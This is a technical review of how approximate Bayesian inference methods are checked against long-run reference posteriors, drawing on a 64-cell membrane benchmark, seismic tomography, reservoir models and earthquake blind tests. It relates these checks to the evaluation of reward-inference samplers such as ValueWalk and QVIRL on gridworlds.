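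An independent sampler would help detect errors specific to ValueWalk. PolicyWalk with HMC is the obvious candidate, since it uses a true maximum and samples rewards directly. Interpolating between the published timings suggests that it would take about eight seconds per effective sample at 64 states, or some 11 hours for 5,000 samples on one board. Ten boards would take less than five days on one machine. If the two samplers agreed closely, researchers could attribute the 0.486 to QVIRL with some confidence. If they disagreed by 0.2 or 0.3, much of that figure would be in doubt, along with the comparison of worst-case returns. The verdict on AVRIL doesn't depend on this check, because its coverage and true returns are measured against the known rewards.

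Ramachandran and Amir used an even more independent check in 2007. They generated many reward functions for a 16-state problem, simulated an expert for each, and kept the functions whose expert produced the observed trajectory. The kept functions are exact draws from the posterior, and the procedure needs no likelihood formula, determinant or Markov chain. They compared these draws with PolicyWalk's samples by eye, on a scatter plot of two states, and found them very close. However, the method rejects far more reward functions as demonstrations get longer. If a simulated expert matches each observed choice 40% of the time, about one reward function in 100 is kept after five choices, but only about one in ten billion after 25. The method is therefore limited to very short demonstrations, where it could test ValueWalk, PolicyWalk and QVIRL together.

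## A 64-parameter membrane problem: how accurate a reference must be

Nobody knows how many independent draws ValueWalk's 5,000 samples per board were equivalent to, so it is hard to say how accurate the gridworld reference was. The applied mathematicians Aristoff and Bangerth (2023) studied the same question on a problem of the same size, and documented their answer in far more detail. *A Benchmark for the Bayesian Inversion of Coefficients in Partial Differential Equations* infers 64 stiffness values of an elastic membrane from measurements of its shape. Its reference took about 30 CPU-years, the equivalent of running one processor core for 30 years. Even so, some properties of the posterior remain poorly known.

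### The membrane and its measurements

A constant force pushes on a square membrane stretched over a frame. An 8 × 8 grid divides the square into cells, and each cell has its own unknown stiffness θ. The deflection u at a point x solves

−∇ · [a(x) ∇u(x)] = 10, with u = 0 along the frame

where a(x) is the stiffness of the cell that contains x and ∇u is the slope of the membrane there. The equation balances the force against the membrane's resistance to bending. A program solves it approximately by laying a 32 × 32 mesh over the square and computing the deflection at the 1,089 mesh corners, which takes a few milliseconds. This step corresponds to solving the planning problem in reward inference: it turns a guess at the unknowns into a prediction, and the sampler has to repeat it for every guess.

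The program then reads off the predicted deflection z(θ) at 169 points and compares it with the measurements z. The likelihood treats the measurement errors as independent and normal, with a standard deviation of σ = 0.05:

L(z | θ) = exp( −Σ (z_k − z_k(θ))² / (2 · 0.05²) )

Stiffness can vary over many orders of magnitude between materials, so the prior depends on its logarithm:

p(θ) ∝ Π exp( −(ln θ_i)² / (2 · 2²) )

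This prior is a density over θ, with its peak at θ = 1. Converting it to a density over ln θ multiplies it by θ, the same kind of correction as the determinant in ValueWalk, and gives a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. The prior median for each stiffness is therefore about 55 and the prior mean about 403. A program that misread the prior and centred ln θ on 0 would sample the wrong posterior, and running it longer would not correct the error.

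Aristoff and Bangerth generated the measurements from a true membrane whose stiffness is 1 everywhere except in a soft patch (0.1) and a stiff patch (10). The prior gives any one cell only a 2.3% chance of having a stiffness below 1.

### Neither a toy nor an oil field

Researchers had usually tested new sampling methods on two kinds of problem. The first was mixtures of normal distributions, which have exact answers but are easy for almost any sampler and don't much resemble the posteriors of real inverse problems. The second was real applications, such as inferring the permeability of an oil reservoir from its production history. Other researchers can rarely reproduce these applications, so each tends to appear only in the paper that introduced it, and nobody can compare two methods on the same one.

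Aristoff and Bangerth wanted something in between. They chose a real physical equation and enough unknowns to make sampling hard, but required each prediction to take at most a second so that they could draw a great many samples. They also specified every detail and released the code.

The noise level was also deliberately set high. Deflections range up to about 0.95, so σ = 0.05 is an error of roughly 5%, much larger than a real instrument would make. With precise measurements, only a narrow range of stiffness values would fit. Deflection is almost linear in stiffness over such a range, so the posterior would be nearly normal. A Laplace approximation would then do well, and the benchmark could not separate good methods from poor ones.

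A one-dimensional version in the paper's appendix makes this easy to check. It has two halves, with stiffness θ₀ and θ₁, a force of 1, and measurements a quarter and three quarters of the way along. The solution simplifies to

u(¼) = (5θ₀ + θ₁) / (32 θ₀ (θ₀ + θ₁))

u(¾) = (θ₀ + 5θ₁) / (32 θ₁ (θ₀ + θ₁))

For true values of 0.1 and 1, the measurements are 0.426 and 0.145. Raising θ₁ to 10 changes them to 0.325 and 0.016. Raising it to 100 changes them only slightly more, to 0.314 and 0.002, because a half that barely bends gives nearly the same measurements as one that doesn't bend at all. With σ = 0.1, the likelihood is 26% of its peak at θ₁ = 10 and 19% at θ₁ = 100, so the posterior has a very long tail. With σ = 0.01, the likelihood at θ₁ = 10 is less than 10⁻⁵⁸ of its peak.

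Aristoff and Bangerth plot the posterior, which is close to normal at noise level σ = 0.01 and banana-shaped at σ = 0.1. Because there are only two unknowns, they could evaluate it without sampling. *Constraint residuals, graph posteriors, and determinant-corrected full-space targets in Bayesian inverse problems* (2026) makes the coefficient of a similar equation depend on a single number, so a grid of 1,001 values is enough for an exact check.

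### From 200 billion samples to 26 million

For the full problem, Aristoff and Bangerth used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, the basic random-walk form of MCMC. Each step proposes multiplying every stiffness by its own random factor, usually within about 7% of 1, and the algorithm accepts just under 24% of these proposals. They ran 2,000 chains of 100 million steps each, which produced 200 billion samples.

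Successive samples are nearly identical, so they contain far less information than their number suggests. The autocorrelation of a chain is the correlation between its value at one step and its value some number of steps later. In these chains it took around 10,000 steps to become negligible, which by the usual rule of thumb means falling to a hundredth of its starting value. The step size explains much of this. A random walk covers a distance proportional to the square root of the number of moves. A poorly determined stiffness can range over 2 or more units of ln θ, and a typical move is 0.0725 units. Covering 2 units therefore takes about (2/0.0725)² ≈ 760 accepted moves, or some 3,200 proposals.

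By this first estimate, each chain holds about 10,000 independent samples. A more careful one adds up the autocorrelation over all gaps and takes the least favourable combination of the 64 unknowns. It gives an effective sample size of about 13,000 per chain. The rest is arithmetic:

2,000 chains × 13,000 = 26 million independent samples

standard error of a mean = standard deviation / √26,000,000 ≈ standard deviation / 5,100

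The membrane reference is 51 times more precise than one with the *posteriordb* minimum of 10,000 draws, but it needed 2,600 times as many draws. Its 26 million independent draws took 30 CPU-years, or about 36 seconds each. At that rate, a single chain could have produced 10,000 of them in around four CPU-days.

Aristoff and Bangerth calculate their published uncertainties more simply. They take the mean of each of the 2,000 chains and divide the standard deviation of those means by √2,000, which gives the standard error of the overall mean. This method doesn't require estimating the autocorrelation, and it works for any reference built from a reasonable number of separate chains.

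Aristoff and Bangerth also had to decide how much of each chain to discard as burn-in, the early stretch in which a chain is still moving from its starting point to the probable region. Burn-in is hard to see in a single chain because the large stiffness values drift slowly up and down throughout. Averaging all 2,000 chains at each step removes most of that drift, and the averages settled after around 20,000 steps. Those steps amount to about two independent samples out of 10,000, so they kept everything. In a run of 100,000 steps, the same burn-in would have been a fifth of the samples.

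A good starting point shortens burn-in, and *A pedestrian's approach to Bayesian methods for inverse problems* (2026) recommends choosing one not too far from the values to be reconstructed. But chains that start at the same point may agree only because none of them has reached a second peak. All 2,000 membrane chains started with a stiffness of 1 in every cell, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would have been with scattered starts, though 100 million steps gave each chain plenty of time to move away.

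### Where 26 million draws are too few

The paper gives the posterior mean of each stiffness with its uncertainty. The table below shows five of the 64 cells, which are numbered row by row from 0 at the bottom left. The last two columns give the standard error as a percentage of the mean, first for the whole reference and then for one chain of 100 million steps.

| Cell | True stiffness | Posterior mean | Error, 2,000 chains | Error, one chain |
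|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (soft patch) | 0.1 | 0.0937 | 0.001% | 0.06% |
| 18 (soft patch) | 0.1 | 0.461 | 2.2% | 97% |
| 27 | 1 | 369 | 0.09% | 3.9% |
| 46 (stiff patch) | 10 | 283 | 0.10% | 4.6% |
| 63 | 1 | 1.60 | 0.01% | 0.4% |

One chain's 13,000 independent draws determine the mean of cell 9 to better than a tenth of a percent but barely constrain the mean of cell 18. The published uncertainty for cell 18 implies a posterior standard deviation of at least 50, more than 100 times the mean. A stiffness that was almost always near 0.1, but 7,400 in one draw out of 20,000, would have roughly this mean and standard deviation. The real tail is surely smoother, but in this example a reference of 10,000 independent draws would more likely than not miss the rare large value. It would then put the mean near 0.1, and its error estimate would be misleadingly small.

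Variances are harder still, because squaring gives the tail even more weight. For the least certain of the 64 variances, the estimates from individual chains have a standard deviation 37.7 times their average. Averaging over 2,000 chains divides this by √2,000, which leaves a standard error of 84%. Aristoff and Bangerth therefore treat only the means as reference values and describe the covariances qualitatively. Neighbouring cells tend to be anticorrelated, since making one stiffer and the next one softer leaves the overall shape almost unchanged. Aristoff and Bangerth estimate that the 169 measurements determine only about 25 to 30 combinations of the 64 unknowns. Medians, or means of ln θ, would have been much easier to estimate precisely, because a few enormous values can't dominate them.

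Cell 27 has a true stiffness of 1 but an exact posterior mean of 369, a gap that is not due to sampling error. Aristoff and Bangerth explain that the membrane is almost level there. Stiffness enters the equation multiplied by the slope, so where the slope is near zero, the measurements provide very little information about the stiffness, and the prior, whose mean is 403, largely determines the posterior. A fast method that returned 1 for this cell would match the true stiffness but be badly wrong about the posterior. Similarly, demonstrations provide very little information about rewards on squares that none of them approach, so the posterior for those rewards also depends largely on the prior.

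### Errors that longer runs cannot remove

If a researcher generates test data with the same solver used for inference, the solver's errors cancel, and the method seems to recover the truth better than it would from real measurements. Specialists call this an inverse crime. To avoid it, Aristoff and Bangerth computed the measurements on a 256 × 256 mesh with a more accurate type of element, and used the 32 × 32 mesh for inference. In general, no choice of the 64 stiffness values will reproduce those measurements exactly.

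The distance between an approximate posterior and a reference posterior is a fair measure of inference error wherever the data came from, because both posteriors depend on the same data and likelihood. The inverse crime matters more for scores against the truth. QVIRL's coverage and returns in the gridworld test are open to the same objection, because the simulated people followed the assumed Boltzmann rule exactly.

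The membrane benchmark also has an unintended symmetry. The soft and stiff patches, the measurement points and the mesh are all symmetric about the diagonal of the square. Random noise in the measurements would have broken the symmetry, but Aristoff and Bangerth added none, so the exact posterior is symmetric too. They noticed this only after using several years of CPU time. A better design would have avoided the symmetry, they write, but it does provide a built-in check on samplers. Cells that mirror each other must have the same posterior mean, so a sampler that gives them different means has a mistake in it.

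In the published table, 27 of the 28 mirror pairs pass this test, agreeing within their stated uncertainties. Cells 1 and 8 do not: their means, 1.2104 and 1.119, are about 13 standard errors apart. The most likely explanation is a misprint, since swapping two digits to give 1.1204 would make the two means agree. The paper's description of the test also wrongly pairs cell 7 with cell 63; by the paper's own numbering, the mirror image of cell 7 is cell 56. Someone who relied on either detail could reject a correct sampler.

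A gridworld study could build in the same test by using a symmetric board and including the mirror image of every demonstration. This would catch indexing mistakes and chains that had not run long enough. It would miss any error that affects both halves of the board equally, such as leaving out ValueWalk's determinant.

Mistakes in the code that evaluates the posterior are easier to find. Aristoff and Bangerth supply ten sets of stiffness values with the correct predictions, likelihoods and priors, so anyone who rewrites the program can check it before sampling. Their own MATLAB version matches the original to about 11 digits or better. Reward inference could easily do the same with a file of ten reward functions, their Q-values and the likelihood of a fixed set of demonstrations under each.

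### Fast methods on related problems

The benchmark is also available through UM-Bridge, a protocol for connecting any inference program to any simulation, which Seelinger, Reinarz and colleagues introduced in *Democratizing uncertainty quantification* (2025). The simulation runs in a container, which packages it with all the software it needs, and exchanges numbers with the inference program over a network. For the membrane, the inference program sends 64 stiffness values and receives either 169 deflections or the posterior density. Seelinger and colleagues chose not to publish results for competing methods alongside their library of benchmarks, because the right measure depends on the purpose and any ranking would soon be out of date.

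According to UM-Bridge's *A Bayesian inverse problem benchmark based on the Laplace equation*, this model doesn't provide gradients. HMC and many variational methods would therefore have to estimate each gradient by changing one stiffness at a time, which takes 64 extra solutions. Aristoff and Bangerth provide a way to measure how much faster another sampler is. They add up the squared relative errors of the 64 means, and for their own chains this total is about 1.9 × 10⁸ divided by the number of steps. A method that reached the same total in a hundredth of the steps would be 100 times as efficient, and they think advanced methods might gain a factor of 100 to 1,000. However, the published uncertainties imply that cell 18 alone accounts for about half of the total, so a method's score depends heavily on how well it samples the tail of that cell's distribution.

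*PosteriorBench* (Yao, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight fast methods on four inverse problems, one of which uses the membrane problem's equation to describe fluid flowing through porous rock. Most of the methods are neural networks that generate plausible solutions. For the reference, Yao and colleagues drew many candidates from the prior, simulated the measurements for each, and kept 100 that fitted well, weighted by fit. On the flow problem, the method with the most accurate mean had an error of 6% in its mean and 41% in its standard deviations. Maps of the error show that the standard deviations were mostly too small.

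One hundred draws are enough for this conclusion. With 100 equally weighted draws from a normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 7%, much less than 41%. But 100 draws are probably too few to tell whether the best method (41.3%) is more accurate than the runner-up (41.8%). Yao and colleagues also varied a setting that controls how strongly one of the methods follows the measurements. The value that gave the best mean didn't give the best standard deviation, a problem similar to the one with λ in AVRIL.

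*A Black Box Variational Inference Scheme for Inverse Problems* (Robalo Rei, Nitzler and colleagues, 2025) tested a variational method on a version with 20 unknowns. The method came within about 5% of the true coefficients after 6,000 simulations, compared with 161,000 for a sampling method. This score measures only the distance from the true coefficients, not whether the method's uncertainty is right. The uncertainty may be wrong because the approximating family treats the 20 unknowns as independent. On the membrane, where neighbouring cells are anticorrelated, such a family would miss much of the posterior's structure. The test data also appear to come from the same mesh as the inference.

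A master's thesis by Page (2026), *Bayesian Inverse Generative Neural Operator*, compares a Laplace approximation with a self-tuning form of HMC on four problems, two of them flow problems. The Laplace approximation failed on two problems and was not consistently better on the others. HMC's 95% intervals contained the true values in 93% to 100% of cases, as long as the unknown coefficients resembled those used to train the prior. When they did not, the intervals could be narrow and still miss the true values, and longer sampling would not have helped because the error came from the prior.

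### How many draws a gridworld needs

A gridworld reference can use far fewer than 26 million draws. Its normal prior on rewards has thin tails, so a rare enormous value can't dominate a mean as it does in cell 18. HMC also makes sampling much faster. A random walk needs 100 times as many steps to travel ten times as far, whereas an HMC path keeps its direction and needs only about ten times as many. Each HMC step takes more computation because it requires a gradient, but in Bajgar and colleagues' timings at 144 states, adding HMC to PolicyWalk still cut the time per effective sample by a factor of 13.

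Judging by its timings, ValueWalk would need about 0.75 seconds per effective sample at 64 states. At that rate, 10,000 independent draws would take about two hours per board, or nine days of computing for all 100 boards. That is enough to measure an error of a tenth of a standard deviation in a fast method's mean, because the reference's own error would be ten times smaller. Measuring an error of a hundredth of a standard deviation equally well would take a million draws, but an error that small would rarely change a decision.

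Small probabilities are more demanding. The relative standard error of an estimated probability p from N independent draws is

√( (1 − p) / (pN) )

For an outcome with a probability of one in 1,000, such as a strong dislike of something the system is about to do, 10,000 draws give an error of 32%. Reducing it to 10% takes about 100,000 draws, or 21 hours per board. That is too long for all 100 boards on a single core, but practical for five or ten of them. The remaining boards could have shorter runs, used only to estimate the means.

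## Seismic imaging: variational methods, resolution tests and blind tests

The membrane benchmark is a simplified version of a problem seismologists face with real data. They record waves at the surface and infer how fast waves travel through each part of the rock below. A wave's travel time is the sum of the delays along its path, so it doesn't show where on the path the slow rock lies. Many maps of the subsurface therefore fit the same recordings, just as many reward functions fit the same choices. Seismologists check their maps against long sampling runs when they have enough computing power. Otherwise, they test whether their methods recover known patterns from simulated data, or hold blind tests in which only the organisers know the answer.

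### Two variational methods against 480 hours of sampling

*Seismic tomography using variational inference methods* (Zhang and Curtis, 2019) is the study closest in design to the gridworld test. Zhang and Curtis simulated a disc of slow rock 2 km in radius, where waves travel at 1 km/s instead of the 2 km/s outside. Sixteen stations in a ring around the disc each acted as both source and receiver, which gave 120 travel times. The unknowns were the wave speeds in 441 square cells, each with a uniform prior from 0.5 to 3 km/s.

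One of the fast methods was ADVI, which also appeared in the *posteriordb* test. It stretches the permitted range of speeds onto the whole number line and fits a normal distribution there, in this case with all the correlations between cells. The other was Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which assumes no particular shape. It starts with several hundred models drawn from the prior, called particles, and repeatedly moves each particle m by a small multiple of

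φ(m) = (1/n) Σ [ k(m_j, m) ∇log p(m_j) + ∇k(m_j, m) ]

The sum runs over all n particles m_j, both gradients are with respect to m_j, and the weight k falls from 1 towards 0 as two particles move apart. The first term pulls particles towards higher posterior density, and the second pushes them away from their neighbours so that they don't all collect at the peak.

| Method | Simulations | CPU hours |
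|---|---|---|
| ADVI | 10,000 | 0.45 |
| SVGD, 800 particles | 400,000 | 8.5 |
| MCMC, same 441 cells | 12,000,000 | 480 |
| MCMC, variable cells | 3,000,000 | 103 |

The first three methods all gave a mean speed of about 1.2 km/s inside the disc, although the true speed was 1 km/s. MCMC gave the same error, so Zhang and Curtis could attribute it to the posterior itself.

The spreads agreed less well. MCMC and SVGD both showed two rings of high uncertainty, one around the edge of the disc and one between the disc and the stations. ADVI showed neither ring clearly, probably because a normal distribution fits this posterior poorly. Zhang and Curtis compared the maps by eye and gave no numerical errors for the means or the spreads. They checked that the fast methods had run for long enough by doubling the iterations, or the number of SVGD particles, which hardly changed the results. Without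 such a check, it is hard to tell a poor approximation from an unfinished one. In *Structure-dependent failure modes of neural priors in acoustic full-waveform inversion* (2026), a variational method had the same computing budget as a single best-fit calculation, which allowed 63 updates instead of 501. The method's poor coverage could come from the short run, the starting point or the approximating family.

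The reference was probably not very precise. Zhang and Curtis kept the second half of six chains of 2 million steps. The membrane chains needed about 7,700 steps per independent draw, and at that rate the kept steps would amount to about 780 independent draws. The steps a random walk needs per independent draw usually grow in proportion to the number of unknowns, which would reduce the total to about 110 and leave each standard deviation uncertain by around 7%. That is precise enough to reveal a missing ring, but not to decide which method is right where SVGD and MCMC differ slightly.

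The fourth method, reversible-jump MCMC, also varies the number and shape of the cells, and it used only about ten unknowns on average. It recovered the disc's speed almost exactly, with a smaller spread. At the edge of the disc, its posterior had two peaks, one at the disc's speed and one at that of the surrounding rock. These differences are not evidence against ADVI or SVGD, because a different description of the rock implies a different prior and so a different exact posterior. For the same reason, a long run of reward inference with one reward per square can't serve as a reference for a fast method that infers weights on a few features.

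Zhang and Curtis then applied the methods to real recordings from the Grane oil field in the North Sea, using 1,846 cells. They omitted the matching MCMC run because it required too much computation. Typical standard deviations were 0.04 km/s for ADVI, 0.055 for SVGD and under 0.01 for reversible-jump MCMC. Based on the small test, they suggested that the SVGD figures might be the most correct. The uniform prior on this field has a standard deviation of 0.058, so if SVGD is right, the recordings provided very little information about any single cell. The small test supports ranking SVGD above ADVI, but it can't establish whether 1,000 particles are enough for 1,846 unknowns.

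Later comparisons gave similar results. In a tomography example supplied with the software package *VIP* (2023), SVGD, a randomised version of it and MCMC produced similar maps of uncertainty, while ADVI's was different. *Variational and Monte Carlo Methods for Bayesian Inversion* (2026) used MCMC to benchmark the same kinds of methods on rock permeability, and found ADVI extremely efficient and SVGD potentially more accurate, though SVGD required far more computation.

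### Reservoir models with 55 million simulations

*Evaluation of Gaussian approximations for data assimilation in reservoir models* (Iglesias, Law and Stuart, 2012) is the best source for numerical errors. Iglesias and colleagues estimated the permeability of an oil reservoir (how easily fluid flows through the rock) at every point of a two-dimensional field. Engineers commonly judge an approximation by whether its intervals contain the true permeability. Iglesias and colleagues object that the result of this test depends on the information in the data as well as the quality of the approximation.

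They therefore ran 110 chains of 500,000 steps for each of three problems, or 55 million simulations per problem. On the first problem, R-hat fell below 1.1, a looser standard than the 1.01 of *posteriordb*. They calculated R-hat only for the 16 broadest patterns of permeability, which account for 76% of the prior variance.

The table compares two approximations with this reference. The first is the Laplace approximation, evaluated both by formula and from 50 random draws. The second, randomised maximum likelihood (RML), adds noise to the data, draws a model from the prior, finds the model that best compromises between the two, and repeats this 50 times. Each entry gives the error in the mean, then the error in the variance. The error in the mean is a percentage of the distance the data moved the mean from the prior.

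| Problem | Laplace, formula | Laplace, 50 draws | RML, 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil only, 9 wells | 3%, 9% | 18%, 26% | 15%, 26% |
| Oil and water, 5 wells | 28%, 14% | 28%, 29% | 25%, 48% |
| Oil and water, 25 wells | 13%, 17% | 18%, 29% | 17%, 31% |

On the oil-only problem, most of the error in the second column comes from using too few draws. A variance estimated from 50 draws of a normal distribution is typically off by 20%, even if the distribution is exactly right. A comparison that used only 50 draws would have made the Laplace approximation look much worse than it is. Ensemble Kalman filters, by contrast, did not converge to the posterior even with thousands of members.

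Iglesias and colleagues also simulated future production. On the five-well problem, they considered the Laplace approximation's mean and variance reasonable, but it described the distribution of total oil production poorly. Similarly, an approximate reward posterior could have acceptable errors for each square but give a badly wrong distribution for the return of a plan that crosses many squares. The comparison should therefore include the returns of a few fixed plans.

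### Full-waveform inversion, where the chains fail to converge

Travel-time tomography uses one number from each recording, while full-waveform inversion uses the whole recorded wave and has to solve the wave equation in every simulation. In *3D Bayesian Variational Full Waveform Inversion* (2022), SVGD, which is meant to be a fast method, took about 23 days on 7,680 processor cores. This is roughly 490 CPU-years, or 16 times the computing time of the membrane reference.

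Imaging problems with around 25,000 unknowns usually have no reference solution. On a two-dimensional problem of this size, *Bayesian Geophysical Inversion using Stein Mixture Variational Inference* (2026) reports that the MCMC runs failed to converge, so it compares variational methods with each other. SVGD and two other methods gave very similar standard deviations, but a version of ADVI that treats all the cells as independent gave different ones.

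Zhao and Curtis (2026), in *Linearised versus Nonlinear Estimates of Uncertainty in Full Waveform Inversion*, also relied on agreement between methods. They compared a Laplace approximation with SVGD and with PSVI, which fits a normal distribution that includes only correlations between nearby cells. The means were similar, but the spreads differed, especially at boundaries between layers. On an image-similarity index where identical maps score 1, the Laplace approximation scored 0.16 with PSVI and 0.18 with SVGD. PSVI and SVGD agreed more closely, but still scored only 0.36 with each other.

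Zhao and Curtis describe SVGD as completely independent of PSVI, which seems too strong. Both methods minimise the same measure of distance from the posterior, and that measure penalises misplaced probability much more than a missed peak. If both missed the same peak, they would still agree. On a second problem, with 25,000 unknowns, SVGD also had only 600 particles, and the differences between them can span at most 599 directions. Zhao and Curtis themselves suspect that 600 particles are too few.

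They repeated the layered example with other data. With higher-frequency waves, which carry more detail, the Laplace approximation became much more similar to the other two methods. With only two sources and ten receivers, all three methods agreed again because their results stayed close to the prior. The methods differed most when neither the data nor the prior dominated. The gridworld test had so few choices per board that it was close to the prior-dominated end. A better test would increase the number of choices in stages, up to several hundred, to find the range where the fast method differs most from the reference.

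Zhao and Curtis also used a check that needs no reference solution. They drew 500 models from each approximate posterior, simulated each model's recordings, and calculated how well these matched the data. Models from the Laplace approximation fitted far worse than those from the other methods. However, when Zhao and Curtis shrank its standard deviations to a fifth of their size and ignored the correlations, its models fitted better than those from either PSVI or SVGD. A good fit is therefore no evidence that a posterior is wide enough. In reward inference, the same check would draw reward functions from the fast posterior and calculate the likelihood of the demonstrations under each. It would detect a method that had ignored the data and returned the prior, but not one whose posterior had collapsed onto a single well-fitting reward function.

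Some recent studies include an MCMC run, but a run that is too short makes a poor reference. *Bayesian Geometric Inversion for Wave Equation* (2026) infers the outline of a body of fast rock from 401 unknowns. A single Laplace approximation took six minutes, and its uncertainty band covered 32% of the true outline. A mixture of several Laplace approximations took 17 minutes and covered 93%, while MCMC took over four hours and covered 87%. The mixture also had the smallest errors against the truth. But the MCMC run was one chain of 40,000 steps from a single starting point, and the study doesn't measure the distance between the mixture and the chain. The mixture may have scored better because it is excellent or because the chain had not converged. The same study has a much clearer test with two unknowns and two equally probable positions for the rock, where the single Laplace approximation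 found only one position.

*Uncertainty-aware Frequency-domain Acoustic Full Waveform Inversion* (2025) treats a 10,000-step chain as converged because its misfit had levelled off. A level misfit shows that the chain has reached a region that fits, but doesn't show that it has explored all such regions. *Accelerating seismic inversion and uncertainty quantification with efficient high-rank Hessian approximations* (2025) is more careful. It uses a quadratic problem, where the uncertainty is known exactly, and warns that a realistic model has no exact reference and that the chains for it had not converged.

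### Checkerboard tests

Many seismologists compute only one best map and then test how much detail it can show. In a checkerboard test, they fill a model with alternating fast and slow squares, simulate the data the real stations would record, and run the inversion. Where the squares reappear, they trust features of that size in the real map. Using the same solver for the simulation and the inversion would again be an inverse crime.

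Lévêque, Rivera and Wittlinger showed in 1993 that such a test can mislead, because an inversion may recover small squares well and still miss larger structures. A row of four cells is enough to see how. Suppose that the data are the three differences in speed between neighbouring cells, each with a noise standard deviation of 1, and that each speed has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If G is the matrix that turns speeds into differences, and the simulated data happen to contain no noise, the posterior mean is

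estimate = R × truth, with R = (GᵀG + I)⁻¹ GᵀG

| True pattern | Posterior mean | Average strength recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.57, −0.86, 0.86, −0.57 | 71% |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.29, 0.57, −0.57, −0.29 | 43% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0% |

The finest pattern is the easiest to recover because it produces a large difference at every boundary. Someone who ran only this test might assume that larger patterns would be at least as easy to recover. Choices also depend on differences, so a commuter's route may be strong evidence of which of two neighbouring streets is better, but little evidence of whether the whole district is pleasant, unless some of the choices lead into or out of it.

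R is called the resolution matrix, and a checkerboard test shows only the result of multiplying it by a single pattern. In a linear problem with normal noise and a normal prior, the posterior covariance equals (I − R) times the prior covariance, so R also determines how wide the posterior should be. Boschi (2003) showed that parallel computers could calculate R exactly for a large global model of the Earth's mantle. Sekiguchi, in *Test of the checkerboard resolution test*, used a reduced dataset to compare checkerboard results with the resolution from a singular value decomposition, an exact matrix method.

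A resolution test can also use random numbers instead of a checkerboard. In *Resolution tests revisited*, Trampert, Fichtner and Ritsema (2013) invert data simulated from a random model and use the result to estimate the average distance over which the inversion blurs the map. This takes no more computation than one checkerboard test. The method assumes that each cell's estimate depends mainly on that cell's true value, and they check this assumption by correlating the random model with its reconstruction. Freissler, Schuberth and Zaroli (2024) note that few studies have analysed resolution for every parameter of a model, because doing so takes so much computation.

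Reward inference could use this test almost unchanged. Choices depend nonlinearly on rewards, so the resolution matrix would vary with the reward function, but a researcher could still calculate it around a chosen one. On an 8 × 8 board, the researcher would raise each of the 64 rewards slightly in turn, simulate many sets of demonstrations, and record the average change in all 64 posterior means. Running the test with both QVIRL and ValueWalk would show whether QVIRL assigns rewards to the wrong squares more often than the exact posterior does. Like the gridworld test, it would not detect errors in the human model.

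### Blind tests of earthquake models

A researcher who knows the planted pattern can also adjust the method until the pattern appears. The Earthquake-Source Inversion Validation project prevents this by keeping the answer secret until a test closes. *The Earthquake-Source Inversion Validation (SIV) Project* (Mai, Schorlemmer and colleagues, 2016) describes its first results. The task is to infer how far and when each part of a fault slipped during an earthquake. Published answers for the same real earthquake can differ strikingly, as they do for the 1999 İzmit earthquake in Turkey, and nobody can look at the fault to check which is right.

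The project began with a simpler exercise in which eight teams used four different programs to calculate the ground motion from the same fully specified small earthquake. Most results agreed closely, but one team had entered unsuitable settings. In reward inference, a shared file of reward functions and their Q-values would catch such mistakes.

The first blind inversion used a simulated earthquake of magnitude 6.6. Teams received noise-free recordings from 40 sites and had to predict the recordings at 16 others. They also knew the exact rock structure, the fault's geometry and the earthquake's starting point and magnitude, which are all uncertain in practice. Even so, their solutions differed by a factor of about 1.5 in seismic moment and about 7 in maximum slip. Seismic moment depends on the total slip over the whole fault, so local errors can cancel in it, but they can't cancel in the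 maximum slip. Of four solutions that reproduced the recordings well, with correlations typically above 0.85, only two resembled the true slip.

In a second test, the organisers gave the teams only approximate values for the fault's angle, the direction of slip and the starting depth. Maximum slip varied between solutions by a factor of about 4, less than in the first test, but only four solutions were rated "good" for their slip maps.

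Unlike a comparison with a reference posterior, blind tests can also expose model error, because the organisers do not have to use the teams' assumptions. In the first test, the organisers simulated the physics of the rupture, which produced slip histories that commonly used simple shapes, such as a rectangle or a triangle, can't reproduce well. The two methods that Mai and colleagues single out as performing particularly well do not prescribe a shape. Adams, Ji and Archuleta (2014) used the project's data to examine the effect of assuming a shape in advance.

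The project's rankings are a limited model for reward inference because they score single maps of slip, so they can't show whether a team's stated uncertainty was right. They also penalise differences that the recordings could never reveal. Gallovic and Ampuero (2015), in *A new strategy to compare inverted rupture models*, propose comparing models using the eigenstructure of the inverse problem, which separates the patterns that the data constrain from those they don't. In the four-cell example, the uniform pattern has an eigenvalue of zero, so such a comparison could leave it out. The STARC distance similarly ignores potential shaping when comparing rewards.

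A blind test for reward inference would need little equipment. An organiser could simulate people with a secret decision rule, publish their choices on a set of boards, and ask each team for a posterior over reward functions instead of a single one. Predicting further choices on the same boards would be too easy, so the organiser should change some of the transitions, then score each team on how well it predicts the simulated people's choices and on the returns its recommended plans earn under the true rewards. A poor score could come from either the inference or the human model. To tell which, the organiser could include some boards where the simulated people follow the published Boltzmann rule, and compute reference posteriors for those boards.

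## Simulated fluid flow: weather filters against the exact posterior

Unlike the rock under a seismic survey, the atmosphere changes while measurements come in, so weather forecasters have to keep revising their estimate of its present state. This is called data assimilation. They run a computer model to get a forecast, correct the forecast with new measurements, and start the next forecast from the corrected state. The forecast inherits errors from the last estimate, and the measurements are noisy and incomplete. A weather model of the early 2010s had around 100 million unknowns and about a million observations to correct them, according to *Accuracy and Stability of Filters for Dissipative PDEs* (Brett, Lam and colleagues, 2012).

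Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a model of that size. *Evaluating Data Assimilation Algorithms* (Law and Stuart, 2012) computed it for a much smaller simulated flow and measured how far the fast approximate methods were from it. Most of the methods recovered the mean fairly well, but most got the variance wrong.

### The Kalman update

Suppose a forecast puts the temperature at 10 °C with a variance of 4, and a thermometer whose errors have a variance of 1 reads 13 °C. If both errors are normal, the posterior density of the true temperature x is proportional to

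exp( −(x − 10)² / (2 · 4) − (13 − x)² / (2 · 1) )

The exponent is quadratic in x, so the posterior is normal too. Its precision, which is one divided by the variance, is the sum of the two precisions: 1/4 + 1 = 1.25, for a variance of 0.8. Its mean is the average of the two values weighted by precision, (10/4 + 13/1) / 1.25 = 12.4. In general, for a forecast with mean m and variance P and an observation y with error variance R,

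K = P / (P + R)

new mean = m + K(y − m)

new variance = (1 − K)P

The Kalman gain K is 0.8 here, so the estimate moves 80% of the way from the forecast to the reading.

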